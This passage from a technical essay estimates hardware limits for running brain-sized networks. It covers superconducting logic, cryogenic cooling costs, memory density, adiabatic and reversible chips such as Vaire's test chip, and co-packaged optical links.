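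The estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five either way, so the remaining gain could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. It also covers only the wires inside the arithmetic unit. Memory access, which takes up much of the running time of brain simulations, may improve less.

The efficiency of graphics processors has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, chips would use up a 207-fold gain in about 21 years, around 2044. Recent manufacturing progress looks slower. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reports that IBM's newest process is up to 70% more energy-efficient than the one it presented in 2021, which corresponds to a doubling every six or seven years. (Chip designers also gain efficiency in other ways, for instance by using coarser numbers.)

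If every part of the best cortex simulation became 207 times more efficient, a brain-sized network running at biological speed would need about 6 kilowatts instead of 1.3 megawatts. By the last section's formula, the largest possible speed-up would rise from 9,000 to 54,000, but with a fixed delay of 1 microsecond per crossing, it would rise only from 5,400 to 9,300. A long chain of dependent steps would gain even less, because part of the saving comes from lower voltages, which make transistors switch more slowly.

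### Superconducting logic

Some metals, called superconductors, lose all electrical resistance when they are cold enough, because their electrons move in pairs. A Josephson junction is two pieces of superconductor with a very thin barrier between them. The pairs can tunnel through the barrier, so a small current crosses without any voltage. A voltage appears when the current exceeds a critical value.

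Single flux quantum (SFQ) logic places these junctions in superconducting loops. The magnetic flux through such a loop can change only in whole units of

$$\Phi_0 = \frac{h}{2e} \approx 2.07 \times 10^{-15} \text{ volt-seconds}$$

where $h$ is Planck's constant and $e$ the charge of an electron. When the current through a junction briefly exceeds the critical value, one unit of flux crosses it and produces a voltage pulse. Mustafa and Köse (2026), in *Interfacing Superconductor and Semiconductor Digital Electronics*, describe the pulse as about 1 millivolt high and 2 picoseconds long, which multiplies out to one unit.

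The current then shifts to the next junction and makes it switch too, so a pulse runs along a row of junctions much as a spike runs along an axon. *Beyond Moore's technologies* (2017) explains that a pulse within a clock period stands for 1 and no pulse stands for 0.

The energy of one switch is roughly the critical current times the flux quantum, or $2 \times 10^{-19}$ joules at a typical current of 100 microamperes. A gate in an ordinary chip uses $10^{-16}$ to $10^{-13}$ joules. Superconducting wires also have no resistance to slow the signal, so they don't need repeaters.

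### Fast circuits and slower processors

IBM worked on a Josephson computer from 1967 to 1983 but gave it up, partly because the type of logic it used could not run much faster than 1 GHz, according to *Josephson junctions, superconducting circuits, and qubit for quantum technologies* (2024). SFQ logic removed that limit. *Low Power Superconducting Microwave Applications and Microwave Microscopy* mentions a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit, running at 350 GHz.

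Larger circuits are much slower. Mustafa and Köse cite an 8-bit processor that runs at 57.2 GHz. Kirichenko and Vernik (2019), in *ERSFQ 8-bit Parallel Arithmetic Logic Unit*, designed a 6,840-junction arithmetic circuit to run at 10 GHz and tested it up to 2.8 GHz. In a large circuit, thousands of junctions have to be nearly identical so that each pulse arrives on time. *Properties of Unshunted and Resistively Shunted Nb/AlOx-Al/Nb Josephson Junctions* (2016) notes that the junctions with the highest current densities allow faster clocks but vary more, which limits how many can work together.

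The clock rate also exaggerates the speed of a dependent chain. In the basic form of SFQ logic, each gate waits for a clock pulse before it passes on its result, while a conventional processor sends a signal through many gates in one cycle. At 57.2 GHz, a cycle lasts 17.5 picoseconds, so an addition that passes through eight gates in a row takes 140 picoseconds. A 5 GHz desktop processor adds two much longer numbers in 200. (The eight gates are an assumption for illustration.)

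### The cost of cooling

SFQ circuits work at about 4 kelvin, or −269 °C. Moving heat from there to a room at 300 kelvin takes at least

$$\frac{300 - 4}{4} = 74$$

watts of refrigeration for each watt of heat. Real refrigerators do much worse. If a large plant reaches 20% of the ideal efficiency, which is an assumption, it uses 370 watts per watt. A switch that takes $10^{-19}$ joules in the cold then costs about $4 \times 10^{-17}$ joules in total. That is still less than a conventional gate uses, but the advantage has shrunk from at least 1,000-fold to a few times at the low end of the range.

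The 57.2 GHz processor uses 11.2 milliwatts, or $2 \times 10^{-13}$ joules per cycle, which is enough for 2 million switching events at $10^{-19}$ joules each. A small 8-bit processor needs far fewer than that per cycle, so most of its energy must go to something other than switching. Kundu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024), in *A System Level Performance Evaluation for Superconducting Digital Systems*, explain that circuits supplied with direct current waste energy in distributing the current. Their own design uses alternating current.

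Cooling can't get around the Landauer limit either. The minimum heat for erasing a bit is 75 times lower at 4 kelvin than at room temperature, but a perfect refrigerator would use just enough energy to cancel the difference. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that works at an estimated five times the physical minimum, with a claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. If cooling takes 370 watts for each watt of heat removed, that advantage would fall to about 2,700-fold. This is still large, but it applies to a single bit, not a whole memory.

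### The shortage of memory

Memory is the bigger obstacle. An older superconducting memory in the references of *Superconductor Digital Electronics* (2016) is very fast, at 380 picoseconds, but holds only 4 kilobits. Kundu and colleagues, at the Belgian research institute imec, have developed a much denser process and compare it with 5-nanometre silicon:

| | Silicon | Superconducting |
|---|---|---|
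| Clock rate | 2 GHz | 30 GHz |
| Transistors or junctions per square millimetre | 170 million | 4 million |
| Area of one memory cell (square micrometres) | 0.021 | 1.86 |
| On-chip memory per square centimetre | 450 megabytes | 4 megabytes |

At one byte per synapse, the $10^{14}$ synapses of a human brain would fill 2,500 square metres of this superconducting memory, or about 22 of silicon. Laid out as a square, the superconducting version would be 50 metres wide. A signal at a third of the speed of light would take half a microsecond to cross it, so a brain with a crossing time of 10 milliseconds could run at most 20,000 times faster than life. Here the low density of the memory sets the width of the machine, not its heat. (The areas and the speed-up are calculated from the table.)

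Kundu and colleagues instead propose keeping most data in ordinary DRAM at 77 kelvin, connected to the processors at 4 kelvin. Reading from it takes 30 nanoseconds on average, compared with 82 on a desktop machine. A pointer chase, in which each step needs an address from the step before, would therefore run less than three times faster than on the desktop, despite the 30 GHz clock.

The researchers calculate that 64 of their processors would train large language models 3.5 to 4.4 times faster than 64 H100s, mainly because data moves faster. Nobody has built the system, and the calculation assumes that each processor has a memory bandwidth of 16 terabytes a second. That is 34 times the baseline design's 0.47 terabytes a second, which is about a seventh of an H100's bandwidth. The researchers say the bandwidth can grow.

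For a brain-sized network the link would be a severe limit. The baseline system has 2 terabytes of memory, so the network would need 50 such systems, and each would take 100 milliseconds to read all its memory once. If each step covers 10 milliseconds of brain time, the network runs ten times slower than life. At 16 terabytes a second per processor, it would run about five times faster than life. (These speeds are calculated and leave out communication between systems.)

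Superconducting circuits may save little energy on arithmetic. In imec's design, a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers and adds the result to a total has about 8,000 junctions. If every junction switched once at $10^{-19}$ joules each, the operation would take 0.3 picojoules including refrigeration, about as much as two operations take in silicon. Fewer junctions may switch in practice. Most of the savings would still have to come from moving data over superconducting wires, which lose almost no energy.

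### Recent superconducting work

Snowcap Compute, a start-up two of whose founders co-wrote the imec paper, raised $23 million in June 2025. According to The Star's *Snowcap Compute raises $23 million for superconducting AI chips* (2025), it plans to have a first basic chip by the end of 2026 and full systems later. Pat Gelsinger, who predicted in 2001 that chips would run at 20 to 30 GHz by 2010, led the investment. eeNews Europe mentions reports of a 25-fold gain in power efficiency, but that is a claim about future chips.

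Researchers are also working on density and memory. *Inductorless Fast Phase Logic* (2026) proposes circuits without the usual inductors and claims that they could be about 100 times denser. *JFS-CryoMem* (2026) presents a cold memory that uses energy on the scale of femtojoules ($10^{-15}$ joules) to read or write. One femtojoule is 10,000 times the energy of an SFQ switch. Refrigeration raises it to about 0.4 picojoules, which is still less than the 5 picojoules needed to read a bit from DRAM.

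The technology is easier to sell for quantum computers, which have to be cold anyway. *Millikelvin digital-to-analog converter for superconducting quantum processors* (2026) cites a quantum computer controlled by superconducting digital circuits inside the refrigerator. Josephson junctions also suit brain-like hardware, because they naturally produce pulses that resemble spikes. Mustafa and Köse point out that such circuits still need somewhere to store their synapse strengths, and that designers currently prefer semiconductor memory.

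### Cooled silicon

Ordinary transistors can also run at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. An ideal refrigerator would need only 2.9 watts to remove each watt of heat, and one at 20% of the ideal would need 14.5. Adding the watt used by the chip itself brings the total to 15.5, so the chip has to use about 15.5 times less energy to break even. Because switching energy depends on the square of the voltage, this requires a voltage 3.9 times lower.

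Thermal voltage, which controls leakage, falls by a factor of 3.9 between 300 and 77 kelvin. If designers could lower all voltages in proportion, a rough calculation suggests that the power saved would barely exceed what the refrigerator uses. A brain-sized network would therefore use about as much power as before, though a more efficient refrigerator would leave some gain. A single chain of steps could still run faster, because cold copper wires carry signals up to about three times faster.

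### Recovering the charge

Adiabatic circuits raise and lower the voltage gradually, so they can return most of the energy on a wire to the power supply instead of turning it into heat.

Suppose a circuit charges a capacitance $C$ to a voltage $V$ through a resistance $R$, with a constant current over a time $t$. The current is $CV/t$, and the heat in the resistance is

$$\left(\frac{CV}{t}\right)^2 R\,t = CV^2 \,\frac{RC}{t}$$

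Suddenly charging a capacitance $C$ to a voltage $V$ produces $\tfrac{1}{2}CV^2$ of heat, however small the resistance. With gradual charging, taking ten times as long produces a tenth of the heat. The energy per operation is then proportional to the clock rate, so the power, which is energy per operation times operations per second, is proportional to the square of the clock rate.

Many slow chips therefore use less power than one fast chip for the same amount of work. The table applies the formula to an adiabatic chip whose clock, output and power are all 1 at full speed:

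| Chips | Clock rate of each | Total work per second | Total power | Time for one chain of dependent steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |

With ordinary chips at a fixed voltage, the power would be 1 in every row. Quanta Magazine (2025) adds that slow reversible chips may need so little cooling that designers can pack them closer together, which shortens the distance data travels. The savings have a limit because slower operations give current more time to leak.

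Gradual charging alone isn't enough to recover the charge. An AND gate outputs 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so a 0 doesn't show which pair went in. If the circuit discards the inputs, it loses the information it needs to steer the charge back. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes software for designing adiabatic circuits, explains that recovering the charge requires "un-computing" the state. The circuit keeps its inputs until it has used the result, then runs the same gates backwards. This takes extra wires, stored values and steps. Logic that works in both directions is called reversible, and in principle it also avoids the Landauer limit.

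### Vaire's test chip

Vaire Computing, a London start-up, has built a test chip named Ice River. The chip raises and lowers the voltage of its logic with a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth as in a pendulum. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in an August 2025 test, Ice River used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation.

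Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that the chip ran at 500 MHz and that a conventional supply would have used 1.77 times as much energy to drive a set of capacitors and 1.41 times as much to drive an adder. The chip therefore saved 44% and 29%. Clarke's *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy* had reported a simulated saving of 50% before the chip arrived. According to eeNews Europe, Vaire's stated goal is an AI processor approaching 4,000 times the efficiency of silicon.

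The measured 29% is useful evidence that the resonator and the logic can work together on one chip, but much weaker evidence that reversible processors will beat good conventional ones. Hannah Earley, Vaire's chief technology officer, told Clarke that the team had deliberately kept the logic simple and unoptimised, and that the second chip would aim for competitive performance, power and area. In April 2026, Peddie still described the company's silicon as proof of concept in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*.

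Simulations suggest that larger savings are possible. In *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026), adiabatic circuits use as little as about a fifth of the energy of ordinary ones, at reduced clock rates. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) combines reversible logic with superconducting parts and calculates that 29/30 of the energy could carry over from one clock cycle to the next, so the refrigerator would have to remove only the remaining thirtieth.

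Reversible logic is a poor choice for a long serial chain because it saves energy only by making each step slower. It suits a brain-sized network better if every synapse has its own circuit. At 1,000 times the speed of life, a millisecond of brain time lasts a microsecond, so the circuits need to switch only a million times a second. That is 500 times slower than Ice River, and by the formula their charging losses could be 500 times lower.

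Such a network would need an enormous amount of silicon. With 1,000 transistors per synapse, at the density of a 5-nanometre chip, it would cover about 590 square metres. Its signals could cross in a quarter of a microsecond, well within the 10 microseconds available. But at the leakage Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu give for modern transistors, the machine would lose about 13 kilowatts however slowly it switched. That is close to what a machine as efficient as the brain would use in total at this speed. (All figures for this machine are calculated, and they leave out the energy of sending spikes.)

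### Optical links

Light in a glass fibre loses very little energy over the length of a data centre, so an optical link uses nearly all its energy at the two ends, to make the light, switch it on and off, and detect it. If a wire uses 0.1 picojoules per bit per millimetre, an optical link that uses 5 picojoules per bit uses less energy than the wire over distances beyond about 5 centimetres.

Most optical links in data centres start at a plug-in module on the front of the machine, 15 to 30 centimetres from the processor according to SemiAnalysis. The electrical signal gets so distorted on the way that a separate chip has to clean it up before a laser can send it. Co-packaged optics puts the optical parts next to the processor or network switch, which shortens the wire and removes the need for the separate chip. SemiAnalysis says this can cut the energy per bit by more than 50%, and that many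 in the industry hope for 80%.

Published power savings depend heavily on which equipment the manufacturer counts. Wevolver's *What is Co-Packaged Optics* (2026) reports experiments in which a 9-watt link replaced a 30-watt module, a saving of 70%. Hengtong (2026), a maker of optical cable, gives a similar figure from Broadcom for the link alone, but only 30 to 40% for whole switches. These are vendors' own numbers, and none of them covers the processors, which use most of a data centre's power.

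Plug-in optical modules, the older design, are also improving. Gazettabyte's *Adtran breaks the 1W barrier with 800G linear pluggable optics* quotes a manufacturer that claims its new module uses 1 picojoule per bit, compared with about 5 for typical co-packaged designs. A broken plug-in module is also easy to replace, while a fault in co-packaged optics can disable an expensive processor.

In a brain-sized machine, links that use less energy would relax the limit on long-distance spikes. The last section estimated that at 5 picojoules per bit, a message identifying the neuron that fired uses nearly all of a brain's energy budget for a spike. If each spike needs only one such message, then at 1 picojoule per bit it would use less than a fifth of the budget, leaving most of it for the synapses. Optical links can also carry a lot of data. Marvell describes a system with four optical engines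 beside each processor, each carrying 6.4 terabits a second, for a total of 3.2 terabytes a second. That is about as fast as an H100 reads its own memory.

Light in a fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in empty space, taking about 5 nanoseconds per metre, and signals in a good copper cable are about as fast. Removing the clean-up chip saves some delay at the ends but doesn't shorten the travel time between them. If every step of a computation needs a result from the other end of a 100-metre hall, each step takes at least half a microsecond, so the computation can't run faster than 2 million steps a second.
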